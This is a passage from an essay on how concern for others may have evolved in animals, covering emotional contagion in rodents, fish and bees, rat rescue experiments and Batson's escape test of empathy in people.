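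Mating requires both sexes to respond to a partner, but in most mammals only the mother cares for the young. If concern grew out of mothering, females should be more responsive than males, at least to infants. Hrdy reports that among langur monkeys, females make more than 99% of attempts to take infants from others, and even females too young to breed approach and hold them. In people, new mothers respond to less urgent cries than new fathers do, though upbringing may explain some of that difference. These findings fit the idea that concern began with parental care, but interest in babies does not by itself show concern for adults.

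Wild baboons show how a bond that began in the family could extend beyond it. Seyfarth and Cheney followed females in Botswana, whose closest bonds were with maternal relatives. Some females without close relatives in the group formed close bonds with others instead. Over 17 years, females with stronger bonds had more surviving offspring, and those with strong and stable bonds lived longer. Healthy females may find it easier both to form bonds and to survive and raise offspring. But if the bonds themselves helped, selection would have favoured females that could become attached to non-relatives when they had no family to rely on.

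Baboons also grunt when they approach a lower-ranking female, which seems to make her less anxious. Seyfarth and Cheney see no obvious benefit to the baboon that grunts, though she may benefit later if grunting helps her make friends.

Lasting bonds may have evolved differently in birds than in mammals. In many bird species both parents feed the young, so mate bonds and parental bonds usually occur together. Mates that preen each other also tend to share parental care and stay together from year to year. Biologists know much less about birds' bonds outside breeding, but Griesser and colleagues cite several examples, including rooks, which live in monogamous pairs and also bond with other rooks. If friendships were most common in birds whose mates stay together for years, regardless of how soon their young leave, mating would be a more likely origin of lasting bonds in birds than in mammals.

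## How does one animal's state come to affect another's?

The third of the five claims is that one animal's state comes to affect another's, and the simplest case is emotional contagion. A parent can respond to its young without this. A ewe can go to her bleating lamb without feeling any of its distress, since an inborn response to the sound would be enough.

Most of the evidence concerns fear and pain in rodents. In *Emotions spread like contagious diseases*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis of 124 rodent studies spanning 80 years, but note that few researchers have looked at whether positive emotions spread.

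An animal may react to another's distress without sharing it. Squeals and sudden movements may alarm it regardless of what the other animal feels, or it may have learned that squeals tend to come before harm to itself. Experiments on contagion therefore have to distinguish a shared state from alarm and from learned association.

### The perception-action model

Preston and de Waal proposed the perception-action model in 2002 and updated it in 2017. Its main idea is that an animal perceives another's state partly by using the brain activity that produces the same state in itself. For a rat that sees another rat in pain, the steps are:

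1. The rat pays attention to the other rat.
2. This automatically activates its own representations of pain, of the situation and of the other rat. These are patterns of brain activity that it has built up partly through experience.
3. The representations prepare the bodily responses that go with pain, such as a change in heart rate.
4. The rat shows these responses unless something inhibits them.

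Contagion is easier to see in the young because adults usually inhibit it. When one newborn in a room starts to cry, the others often join in.

The model predicts that contagion will be stronger between familiar animals, because they pay more attention to each other and have richer representations of each other. It should also be stronger between similar animals, such as two of the same species or sex, and when the observer has had the same experience as the animal it is watching.

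In 1959, Russell Church tested how a rat's past experience affects its response to another rat's distress. As Liu and colleagues describe, a rat that was pressing a lever for food stopped when it saw another rat receive electric shocks. The effect lasted longest in rats that had earlier felt shocks at the same moments as another rat, and was weaker in rats that had felt shocks at other times. Rats that had never felt a shock also pressed less, but soon got used to the other rat's distress.

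Experience therefore strengthens the response but is not needed to start it. The results fit the model, but they also fit learned association, since a rat that was shocked together with another rat may have learned to treat the other's distress as a warning.

### Pain in mice

Researchers in Jeffrey Mogil's laboratory at McGill University noticed that mice from the same cage reacted differently to pain depending on the order of testing. Mogil told New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) that the waiting mice were like people in a dentist's lobby who see one patient after another come out in pain.

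Langford, Crager and colleagues (2006), in *Social Modulation of Pain as Evidence for Empathy in Mice*, tested whether seeing another mouse in pain affects how a mouse responds to its own pain. They injected mice with dilute acetic acid, which causes a mild stomach ache and makes them writhe by stretching out their bodies. They put the mice in clear cylinders, either alone or in same-sex pairs. Mice writhed more when their partner was also in pain than when they were alone, but only if the partner was a cagemate. The effect developed after the mice had lived together for two to three weeks, and they did not have to be closely related.

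Cagemates also tended to writhe at the same time. If each of two mice writhes in 30% of the moments sampled, both should be writhing in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them by chance. Langford and colleagues calculated the chance overlap for each pair and found that the real overlap was larger, especially between cagemates. But *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* notes that their writhing was not tightly synchronised, so the mice were not copying each movement.

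The mice seem to have sensed each other's state by sight. An opaque barrier between two cagemates removed the effect, but making mice deaf, damaging their sense of smell or preventing them from touching did not. The mice probably still used smell to recognise each other.

Alarm alone is an unlikely explanation, because pairs of strangers showed more signs of stress than cagemates but did not writhe more when together. Another experiment used formalin, an irritant that makes mice lick the sore spot. Mice given a strong dose licked less next to a cagemate given a weak dose than next to one given a strong dose. Mice given a weak dose licked slightly more if their cagemate had a strong one. Alarm might change how much pain a mouse shows, but it does not easily explain why licking rose or fell with the cagemate's pain.

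The best evidence against imitation comes from a heat test. After watching a cagemate writhe, mice that had received no injection pulled their paws away from a hot beam sooner than before, becoming about as sensitive to heat as mice injected with acid. Pulling back a paw is nothing like writhing, so they cannot have been copying. Learned association is also unlikely, because the experiment did not train observers to expect pain when a cagemate writhed.

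Later work complicates the prediction about familiarity. According to *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research*, strangers show the same effect as cagemates if they first receive a drug that stops the body from making stress hormones. When people put a hand in painfully cold water, pain also spread between strangers if researchers had first reduced their stress with either the drug or a shared social experience.

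Familiarity may therefore matter because strangers are stressful to be near, rather than because an animal represents a companion in more detail. If so, coordinated behaviour would also have a role in contagion, because grooming or playing together could make another animal less threatening and so allow its state to spread.

Pain and fear may also spread in different ways. *Altered nociceptive behavior and emotional contagion of pain in mouse models* found the cagemate effect again in ordinary mice but not in two strains used to study autism. One of these strains had caught fear normally in earlier studies. Different pathways from the same brain region seem to carry pain and fear, so an animal that catches one emotion will not necessarily catch others.

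### Rat neurons that respond to another's pain

If the perception-action model is right, some of the brain cells that are active when an animal is in pain should also be active when it sees another in pain. In people, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the front of the brain, is active in both situations. But a brain scan pools the activity of millions of cells, so it cannot show whether the same cells are active in both.

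In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) recorded from this region in 17 rats while each watched another rat receive shocks to its feet. As a control, the researchers sometimes sent the shock to an empty grid beside the other rat. They also tested the observer alone, heating its paw or tail with a laser until it hurt, or playing a tone it had learned to fear.

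They could follow 84 individual cells through all these tests. Of these, 59 responded more to the other rat's shocks than to the control:

| Response of the 59 cells when the observer was alone | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| To its own pain but not to the feared tone | 25 |
| To the feared tone but not to its own pain | 11 |
| To both | 3 |
| To neither | 20 |

By chance, only about three cells would have responded to the rat's own pain. Carrillo and colleagues also trained a computer program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the cells' activity. Without further training, the program could distinguish the painful laser from harmless versions of it. The cells therefore seem to represent both rats' pain in a similar way.

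The researchers then used a drug to temporarily silence the region in six other rats. Compared with eight rats given salt water, these rats froze much less when another rat was shocked, but just as much at the feared tone. This counts against the idea that the region's activity reflects only general alarm, because silencing it should then have reduced both responses. It also shows that the region helps to cause the observer's reaction.

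The response may be learned. All the observers had felt shocks a few weeks earlier, because rats without this experience do not reliably freeze when they see another rat shocked. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a rat in pain hears its own squeals, which strengthens the connection between the sound and the pain, so that another rat's squeals can later activate the same cells as its own pain.

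This explanation is compatible with the perception-action model, which allows representations to depend on experience. If it is right, earlier pain from the laser, which does not make rats squeal in the same way, should prepare them less well for another rat's shocks.

The cells could still be registering danger to the observer. Carrillo and colleagues propose to test this by making the observer's surroundings feel safer. If the cells then respond less to the other animal's shocks, they probably represent the observer's own risk. If they respond as strongly as before, they more likely represent the other animal's distress.

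Contagion may also work in both directions. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* reports statistical evidence that the observer's freezing affects how much the shocked rat freezes. This is mutual entrainment in the loose sense. Contagion can also be useful without concern for the other animal, because each rat can use the other's fear to judge how dangerous the situation is.

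### Fear in zebrafish

Zebrafish freeze when they see a distressed zebrafish in a separate tank. Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*, tested fish that lacked either oxytocin or its receptor. *The Role of Oxytocin in Early-Life-Stress-Related Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports that, unlike normal fish, these mutants did not freeze. Giving oxytocin to fish that could not make it restored the response.

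Because the tanks were separate, the observers were probably not reacting to a chemical in the water. To exclude plain alarm, we also need to know how the mutants react to a danger they detect themselves. If they freeze normally, oxytocin matters for catching fear from others, and not just for being afraid.

The hormone's effect also makes it unlikely that the mutants behaved as they did simply because they had failed to learn. A dose of oxytocin could allow them to act on an association they had already learned, but it could not supply one they had never formed.

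Many of the brain areas involved in contagion in fish correspond to areas involved in contagion in rodents. Fish and mammals last shared a common ancestor more than 400 million years ago, so the mechanism may be very old. Familiarity may matter in fish as well, since *Sex differences in social buffering and social contagion of alarm responses* cites an earlier study in which zebrafish reacted more to an alarmed fish they knew.

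Oxytocin could play this role without producing affection. The biologist Hans Hofmann told the Associated Press (2023) that the hormone works more like a thermostat that sets what is socially important at the moment, which may lead an animal to court or to run away. In the perception-action model, oxytocin might make a fish pay attention to its companion without affecting any later steps.

### The Russian doll model

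Contagion is much simpler than understanding what another animal needs. De Waal's Russian doll model connects the two by treating them as layers, like a set of nested wooden dolls:

- At the centre is the perception-action mechanism, which produces emotional contagion.
- Around it is concern for the other. The observer distinguishes the other's emotion from its own, and takes some account of the other's situation.
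- The outer layer is perspective-taking, in which the observer understands the other's particular need and can fit its help to it.

The outer layers evolved later and still depend on the inner ones. De Waal gives the example of a young ape stuck in a tree. Its mother often whimpers when she hears it whimper, which looks like contagion. She then returns, sways her own tree towards the young ape's and stretches her body across the gap as a bridge. To do this, she has to understand why it is upset and where it wants to go.

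De Waal's Russian doll model also covers imitation. He thinks that mimicking another's movements, coordinating with it and copying what it does all grew from the same perception-action mechanism as empathy. If so, coordination and empathy are related, although neither has to produce the other. His evidence includes the finding that highly empathetic people unconsciously mimic others more. But an animal can catch another's emotion without copying its movements, as rats do when they catch a companion's fear but do not copy its jumps.

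De Waal argues that without shared emotion, perspective-taking would be "a cold phenomenon" that could lead to torture as easily as to help. This is a good reason to think that kindness requires more than understanding, but it does not show that understanding requires shared emotion. A torturer who knows exactly what will hurt seems to be a counterexample.

Newen and colleagues make a similar objection. People with psychopathy can be very good at working out what others think and feel, yet they lack concern, which the model treats as more basic than this ability. A more ordinary example is an anaesthetist who calms a patient without feeling any fear. Rats pose the opposite problem. They free trapped cagemates, which looks like help fitted to a need, but there is almost no evidence that they can take another's perspective.

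Newen and colleagues also use people with narcissistic personality disorder as an example. Preston and colleagues reply that these people can share feelings, though they do so less or are less motivated to. Newen and colleagues answer that such people may still often understand others with little or no shared feeling.

Both sides could be right if the model describes where understanding comes from. The anaesthetist may have first learned what fear is like by being afraid, and now recognise it without feeling it. The examples then barely weaken the model, but they do rule out the stronger claim that every act of understanding involves contagion. The rats are harder to explain this way, unless their help depends on something simpler than perspective-taking.

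### Five dimensions instead of layers

Newen and colleagues replace the layers with a profile on their five dimensions. Each dimension has four or five features, which they score as absent (0), weakly present (2) or strongly present (4). A species' score on a dimension is the average of its feature scores. For example, rats score 2 for mimicking movements, 4 for catching good or bad feelings, 2 for recognising basic emotions such as fear, and 0 for recognising complex ones such as shame. Their score for registering another's feelings is therefore (2 + 4 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 2.

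Humans score 4 on every dimension. Averaging Newen and colleagues' ratings for the other groups gives these profiles:

| Dimension | Rats and mice | Great apes | Dogs and wolves | Crows, ravens and jays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering feelings | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Registering the situation | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Taking another's perspective | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Flexible behaviour | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
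| Social coordination | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Dogs and wolves score higher than crows and their relatives on registering feelings but lower on registering the situation, so neither group is simply a step above the other. Rats can score fairly high on social coordination while scoring close to zero on perspective-taking, which one would not expect from the Russian doll model. Newen and colleagues predict that rats will respond less appropriately than humans when helping requires understanding a complicated situation.

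The scores are rough. An ability can score zero because nobody has tested for it, as with rats' ability to notice each other's preferences. Each group gets the highest score of any of its species, so the profile for great apes may not fit chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans exactly. The averages also give equal weight to very different abilities, so using tools counts as much towards flexibility as controlling an impulse, although tool use seems less relevant to empathy.

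Newen and colleagues begin with a human example in which a man cares about his elderly neighbour, but they deliberately replace caring with flexibility and social coordination in their profile because caring is hard to observe in animals without language. For the origin of benevolence, this is the most important omission. The profile is useful for comparing what animals can register and how they respond, but not for determining whether they want the other to be better off.

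### What contagion leaves open

An animal that catches another's emotion may respond in different ways. De Waal notes that a frightened animal may hide or flee, while a mother who catches her infant's distress may warm or nurse the infant. When a young rhesus monkey screams after being punished, other infants may embrace it or pile on top of it. They seem to be looking for comfort themselves.

Rats' responses vary as well. In one early experiment, a rat pressed a bar to lower another that was hanging in a harness. But in a 1964 study by G. E. Rice, a rat that could have pressed a bar to stop another's shocks went to the farthest corner and crouched there without moving. It may have been too distressed to help.

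Other animals' emotions can also be useful to an observer with no interest in helping. In *Social information about others' affective states in a human‐altered world*, Hahn, McDowall and colleagues (2026) argue that animals use others' emotions to decide what to approach and avoid. Great tits that had watched another bird drop seeds and wipe its beak, as if in disgust, later avoided the same food. Sheep preferred pictures of calm sheep to pictures of stressed ones. A sheep with this preference would tend to move away from a companion in distress.

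Fear and pain prepare an animal to protect itself, so an animal that catches these states from another can just as naturally flee as help. The mouse that watched its cagemate writhe became quicker to pull its own paw away from the heat, but this did not help the cagemate.

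## When an animal helps, is it moved by the other's need?

The fourth claim is that a shared state moves an animal to help. A rat that catches a trapped companion's distress and then frees the companion may want the other rat to be better off, or may only want its own distress to stop. Batson found a way to tell these motives apart in people, and several laboratories have tried something similar with rats.

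### Batson's escape experiments

Leaving relieves personal distress, but it does not satisfy concern, because the other person is still in need. Making it easy to leave should therefore reduce helping among distressed people but not among concerned ones.

In the best-known test, published by Batson and colleagues in 1981, 44 female students each watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine seemed to find the shocks very hard to bear, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half of the students could leave if they refused, while the others would have to keep watching. To vary how much concern the students felt for Elaine, the researchers had shown each of them a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine's values and interests were either much like the student's own or very different.

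| Students who offered to take Elaine's place | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Most students who thought Elaine was different from them left if they could. Those who thought she was similar mostly helped whether or not they could leave, as Batson had predicted. Each percentage comes from only 11 students, but Batson's group found the same pattern in other experiments.

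The design rules out only the wish to stop watching Elaine suffer. A student who felt sorry for her might have helped because she expected to feel guilty after leaving, like Stich's parent, who helps because it expects to feel bad otherwise. She might also have looked forward to Elaine's relief, or hoped that helping would lift her own sadness. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued for this last motive in 1987, and later suggested that people help those in whom they see part of themselves. Batson tested several of these explanations one at a time. For example, concerned students still tended to help when they had a good excuse not to, which should have reduced any guilt. But the students could have had a different selfish motive in each experiment.

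Rats probably don't expect to feel guilty for not helping, so an escape test could rule out more explanations for helping in rats than in people. But rats like company, and a rat that frees another usually gets it, so company could be the motive.

### The trapped rat

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a rat in an arena with a cagemate locked in a clear plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping its door over. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. Rats that kept failing tended to give up, so after a set time the experimenter opened the door halfway, and the researchers did not count those sessions as openings.

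Most of the free rats learned to open the door, after about seven days on average. Other rats took part in three control conditions:

| What was in the arena | Rats that became regular openers | Explanation the control tests |
|---|---|---|
| A trapped cagemate | 23 of 30 | – |
| An empty tube | 2 of 20 | Rats like opening tubes |
| A tube with a toy rat inside | 1 of 8 | Rats want to reach any object inside |
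| An empty tube, with a free cagemate behind a screen | 2 of 12 | Rats open doors whenever a cagemate is near but out of reach |

The results count against all three explanations. The rats also did not seem to open the door by accident. At first they froze when it fell over, but later they opened it the same way each time and no longer froze.

To test whether rats opened the door for company, the researchers changed the tube so that the trapped rat came out into a separate arena. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept releasing their cagemates for about four weeks, even though they could not join them. When the tube was empty, they gradually stopped opening it.

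Other rats could open two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. *Why help others?* reports that most of them freed the cagemate first, but Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found no difference in how quickly the rats opened the two. The free rats ate 3.5 of the chips on average, compared with 4.8 when the other tube was empty, and the freed rats ate the rest. Rats therefore value freeing a cagemate about as much as chocolate, but the experiment does not show why.

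The trapped rats may also have made noises that the free rats wanted to stop. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues thought this unlikely because only about 15% of the sound samples contained alarm calls. Among males, however, 20–27% of samples contained them in the first three days, when the rats had the most to learn.

The paper presents the results as evidence of empathy but is more cautious about motive, concluding that rats open the door to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". The experiment did not separate personal distress from concern for the trapped rat.

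### Company, curiosity or rescue?

Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that rats open the door to get company. The nine rats in the separate-arena test had spent 12 days learning that opening the door brought a cagemate out to them. When Silberberg's group used untrained rats and made the trapped rat exit farther from the free rat, the free rats did not learn to release it. Rats that had learned to release a cagemate kept touching the door even when this released nobody.

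Rats may therefore need company to learn to open the door, but the prospect of company is a less convincing explanation of why the nine rats continued. They stopped opening an empty tube, so they were not acting only from habit, and any expectation of company should have faded after weeks without it.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents*, directly varied contact between rats. They first used chocolate to train rats to open a restraining box by touching a sensor. Rats that could then enter the chamber containing the box took about a minute to open it throughout the nine days of testing. Rats that had to stay in their own chamber took nearly 5 minutes at first and more than 12 by the last three days. On the final day, 73% of them did not open it within the 15 minutes allowed.

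This seems to support Silberberg. But the rats opened the box at least as quickly when it held a toy or nothing, so they may have wanted to explore the other chamber rather than have company. Training with chocolate may have encouraged this. Prior training does not always have this effect, though. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats that had also been trained beforehand opened the door sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube.

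Rodents may also be interested in the tube itself. Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues (2019), in *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest*, tested mice that could free a cagemate by gnawing through a paper lid. The mice did not open a clear tube containing a ball of yarn, although they spent more time near it than near an empty tube. When white tape hid the yarn, they opened the tube about as quickly as one containing a cagemate. After freeing one of two trapped cagemates, the mice often spent time in the vacated tube and were slow to free the second cagemate.

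Mice therefore open tubes for reasons other than rescue, so opening one is not enough to show concern. But the result with hidden yarn doesn't show that curiosity is also their reason for freeing a cagemate they can see. The same action can have different motives, as when a person opens a parcel out of curiosity but opens a jammed door to let a friend out.

Silva, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, tested whether rats free trapped companions out of curiosity about the tube. They added a second door that stopped rats from going in after a release. The rats still freed their companions, so access to the tube was not essential. Rats that spent more time with the companion afterwards were no quicker to open the door, which is weak evidence against company as the motive. However, eight of the best openers kept opening the door when no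 rat was inside. Silva and colleagues suggest that a trapped companion prompts rats to learn to open the door, and that they may then keep opening it because they have learned to.

In *Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction*, Cox and Reichel (2019) put the distressed rat in water instead of a tube. In a two-chamber apparatus, a rat could release its soaked companion and then be with it. In a three-chamber version, the released rat went into a separate compartment, and rats still learned to help. This is the best evidence that company is not the only reward, and exploring the tube could not have been the reward either, since there was none. But the rats may have helped to relieve their own distress at their companion's distress.

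Newen and colleagues contrast this result with an experiment by Heslin and Brown, in which rats did not help when they could not interact with the other animal afterwards. Newen and colleagues conclude that rats have a form of empathy, but not the full human kind. The results may also conflict simply because being soaked is worse than sitting in a tube.

### Is a rat in a tube distressed?

Rats dig burrows and may be comfortable in a narrow tube. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, locked eight rats in the kind of tube used in the 2011 experiment for most of each 20-minute session, over four or five sessions. They then left the tube open. The rats spent about 20% of their time in it, although it took up only 6.6% of the floor. In an earlier experiment from the same group, rats that had been locked in a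 tube for ten minutes learned to press a lever to get back in.

If the trapped rat is comfortable, the free rat cannot be responding to its distress. Rats that had never been locked in the tube spent about 40% of their time in it. The difference between them and rats that had been locked in was not statistically significant, but with eight rats in each group the researchers could easily have missed a real one. A rat might also like a tube it can leave and still dislike being locked in.

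Nugroho and colleagues also quote a finding by Kalamari and colleagues, in which clearer distress led to less help, that is harder to reconcile with concern. When Kalamari's group used a cylinder so small that the trapped rat struggled and soiled itself, the free rats kept away and never pressed the lever to release it. Rice's rat that crouched in a corner while another received shocks may have reacted the same way.

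Experiments with soaked animals give clearer evidence that need matters. *Why help others?* describes prairie voles that opened a door to rescue soaked companions but were less inclined to open it for dry ones. Soaked and dry companions both offered company, so the voles must have been responding to something about the soaking, such as the companion's distress or its unusual behaviour.

### Giving the rat a way out

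*Helping Behavior in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) When an Escape Alternative Is Present* (Carvalheiro, Seara-Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) came closest to repeating Batson's test with rats. The researchers added a dark compartment where the free rat could get away from the one trapped in a tube. Because rats also avoid bright places, the free rat had two reasons to enter the compartment. If it only wanted relief from its own distress, it should have gone in and left the tube closed.

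All but one of the rats with this escape route still learned to open the tube, though they took longer than rats with no escape route. Relief from distress was therefore probably not their only motive. It may have been one motive, or they may have been slower only because they spent time in the dark. They could also have opened the tube for company. The trapped rat's struggling did not affect how soon the free rat opened the tube, but free rats opened it sooner when both rats explored more, which suggests that the free rat was often curious or playful.

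In a second experiment, Han and colleagues removed both rewards at once by giving rats a dark chamber to escape to and keeping some of them away from the trapped animal. These rats again became slower to open the box over time, but half still opened it on the last day. That is a higher proportion than without the dark chamber, although an escape route should reduce helping if personal distress motivates it. Han and colleagues think the dark chamber calmed the rats, which let them keep helping. But these rats also opened the box for toys, so it is unclear whether they were trying to help.

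Researchers have also used drugs to test the role of distress. *Helping behavior in rats* reports that a benzodiazepine, an anti-anxiety drug, stops rats from opening the door for a trapped companion. Ben-Ami Bartal and other researchers reported in 2016 that drugged rats still opened a tube to get chocolate, so the drug had not simply made them too sleepy to help. A rat may therefore need to be somewhat upset to help. This is consistent with helping out of either personal distress or concern, since a person who feels nothing when a friend is in pain may not help either.

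Rats will sometimes give up food to spare another rat pain. In *Exploring rodent prosociality*, Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025) describe an experiment with two levers that both delivered food, one of which also shocked a neighbouring rat. Rats pressed the harmful lever less once it caused shocks, but this effect weakened when that lever delivered three pellets and the harmless one delivered one. A dislike of the neighbour's squeals can explain this choice, because the rat could not get out of earshot, but a desire for company or interest in a tube cannot.

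### Consolation in prairie voles

Comforting another animal is simpler than freeing it, because the helper does not have to learn how to open a door. James Burkett and colleagues studied comforting in prairie voles in 2016. They separated two voles that lived together, gave one of them mild shocks out of the other's sight, and then reunited them. The unharmed vole began grooming its partner within the first minute and groomed it more than after a separation without shocks.

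Both kinds of reunion offered company, so a wish for company cannot explain the extra grooming. The grooming also helped. Shocked voles that rested alone were later more anxious than voles that had not been shocked, but shocked voles that spent the same time with their partner were not.

Voles groomed partners and relatives they knew, but did not console strangers. The observers' stress hormones rose when they could see a shocked cagemate but not touch it, so they also seemed to share their partner's state. The extra grooming disappeared when the researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, where Carrillo and colleagues found cells that respond to another rat's pain.

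These results fit well with the claims that a bond makes one animal sensitive to another, that the other's stress affects it, and that it then does something that relieves that stress. But a vole that has caught its partner's stress may groom the partner to calm itself, particularly if touch soothes both animals, as the caring-touch hypothesis suggests. Burkett's experiment did not give the observer another way to calm down. If voles with a dark, quiet nest nearby still went to their partner first, self-soothing would be a less likely explanation.

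Familiarity limits helping in rats too, but less strictly. According to *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, rats free strangers of their own strain, but free strangers of another strain only after living with a rat of that strain.

### Mice and unconscious companions

In 2025, the laboratories of Li Zhang at the University of Southern California and Weizhe Hong at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that mice tend unconscious companions. In Zhang's experiments, a mouse placed with an anaesthetised cagemate sniffed and groomed it, then licked and bit its mouth and often pulled its tongue out. If the researchers had put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse usually removed it. Mice tended familiar companions more than strangers, and stopped when the companion woke up. Anaesthetised mice that were tended recovered sooner.

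When a mouse pulls an unconscious companion's tongue forward, it looks like first aid, since this can open the airway. The unconscious mouse does not squeal or struggle, so the helper is not trying to stop an unpleasant noise.

But the helper may not know that the other mouse is in danger. It may be curious about a companion that has stopped responding, or it may want a reaction and bite the mouth because that produces the strongest one. Waking the companion also gives the helper company again. Even if these explanations are right, the behaviour could still have evolved because it saves lives. Researchers could test them by comparing how a mouse treats two equally unresponsive companions, only one of which has difficulty breathing. A mouse that only wants a reaction should treat both alike.

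### Shared pain and shared fear

Sharing another's distress does not seem to be enough to produce help, because an animal's response depends greatly on which kind of distress it shares. In *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2024) combined experiments on rats and mice and found that rodents that had been with a companion in pain tended to approach it, groom it and lick the sore place. Those that had been with a frightened companion tended to avoid it, especially if they had seen what frightened it.

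Du and colleagues conclude that pain and fear spread with opposite "emotional valence", meaning that pain draws animals together and fear drives them apart. However, they define valence by the behaviour itself, counting approach and grooming as positive and avoidance as negative, so valence doesn't explain why the animals respond differently.

Danger to the observer is a more likely explanation. In the pain experiments, the companion typically had an injection, which did not threaten the observer. In the fear experiments, the companion received electric shocks, which also hurt, but an observer that saw them had reason to think it might be shocked next. This would explain why witnessing the shocks made avoidance stronger. It would also explain why Burkett's voles approached partners that had been shocked, since these observers had not seen the shocks and met their partners somewhere safe.

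So an animal that shares another's state may or may not help it. The fourth claim is more plausible if it covers only observers that are fairly safe and not too upset. A mother answering her pup's cries in the nest usually meets both conditions, which fits the view that concern began with parental care.

### How far a test can reveal a motive

Animals cannot report their motives, but different motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. A rat that helps to get company should lose interest in helping when it can get company without it, and a rat that helps to relieve its own distress should leave when leaving is easier. Experiments have shown that neither curiosity about a tube nor the reward of contact explains all helping in rodents, but no single experiment has convincingly ruled out contact, curiosity, habit and personal distress all at once.

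Even an experiment that did so might show only that rats have an urge to open doors for soaked companions. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* points out that rats dig at and bite the tube much as ants do when they free a trapped nestmate, so we can learn little about an animal's mind from rescue alone. An animal that wants the other's good should also act differently when something else would help more.

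Once a rat has learned to let its companion out of a wet chamber into a dry one, researchers could make the dry chamber cold and the wet one warm and dry, then let the helper experience both. A rat that wants its companion to be comfortable should now leave the door shut, even though opening it has always helped before. If the rat also found new ways to help without training, concern would explain its behaviour better than a collection of separate habits would. We would still be inferring that concern, as we do when we conclude that Batson's students cared about Elaine.

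## Do insects share one another's states, or only help?

Ants free trapped nestmates much as rats free trapped cagemates, but the ants start within minutes and don't need days of learning. If an ant can do this without being affected by its nestmate's state, a rescue is poor evidence that any rescuer shares the trapped animal's distress.

Fireflies and burying beetles coordinate without apparent concern for each other. Until 2025, nobody had shown that one insect's emotional state could affect another's.

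### Optimism in bumblebees

A *judgement-bias test* measures how an animal responds to an ambiguous signal. People in a bad mood tend to expect the worse outcome when a situation is ambiguous, and researchers use the test to look for the same tendency in animals. Mendl (2026), in *Shared feelings?*, counts more than 200 studies that have used it since the first, on rats.

Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues used it in *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* (2025). They trained each bee to forage among eight artificial flowers, which were all blue in half the sessions and all green in the other half. For half the bees, blue flowers held sugar water and green ones held plain water, while the rest learned the opposite. Within eight trials, the bees flew sooner to the rewarding colour. The researchers then showed them flowers of in-between colours, which held no sugar, and timed how long each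 bee took to land.

Shortly before the test, 24 bees found an unexpected drop of strong sugar water in the tunnel to the flowers, and another 24 found nothing. The bees that had drunk the sugar water landed sooner on flowers of the middle colour.

Mendl suggests that a mood may work like a prior probability, a starting estimate that an animal adjusts when it gets new evidence. Suppose a bee starts out treating sugar and water as equally likely. The middle colour fits both equally well, so the bee's estimate of sugar stays at 50%. If a lucky find has raised its starting estimate to 70%, the estimate stays at 70%. The test depends on ambiguous colours because mood changes the estimate much less when the bee sees the trained colour. If that colour is 19 times as likely to go with sugar as with water, the same rise in the starting estimate raises the final estimate only from 95% to about 98%.

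### Thirty seconds with a rewarded bee

To test for contagion, the researchers let a bee meet another bee for 30 seconds before it saw the flowers. Each group again had 24 bees.

| Before the test, the bee | Quicker to land on the middle colour? |
|---|---|
| Drank sugar water itself | Yes |
| Found nothing | No |
| Met a bee that had just drunk sugar water | Yes |
| Met a bee that had drunk nothing | No |
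| Met a rewarded bee in the dark | No |
| Saw a rewarded bee through a long clear partition | Yes |
| Saw a rewarded bee through a short clear partition | No |

Bees that had met a rewarded companion in the light were as quick as bees that had drunk the sugar themselves. This effect did not occur in the dark, where the bees could still touch and smell each other, so a trace of sugar on the companion was not enough to cause it. The effect did occur when the long partition prevented contact, which suggests that bees pick up something by sight.

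The short partition is harder to explain, since the bees could see each other through it too. Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues think that bees need a close view, and that the long partition forced them to stay near it. Mendl points out that the researchers could check this by comparing how long the bees spent close together in the two set-ups. With only 24 bees in a group, the researchers may also have missed a weaker effect. Nobody yet knows what a bee sees in a rewarded companion that produces the effect.

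Excitement could make a bee fly faster without making it more optimistic, so the researchers trained other bees, 48 in each group, in a T-shaped maze. When the maze was one colour, one arm held strong sugar water; when it was another colour, the other arm held weaker sugar water. When the maze was an in-between colour, rewarded bees were more likely than controls to choose the arm associated with the better reward, which speed cannot explain. Mendl describes these bees as having drunk sugar themselves, but the researchers' data files list them as bees that had met a rewarded or an unrewarded companion. If the files are right, the maze result also rules out excitement as an explanation of the contagion.

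### A shared mood or a tip about food?

A bee might learn from a well-fed companion that food is available. This would raise its starting estimate just as a good mood would, so the flower test cannot distinguish the two.

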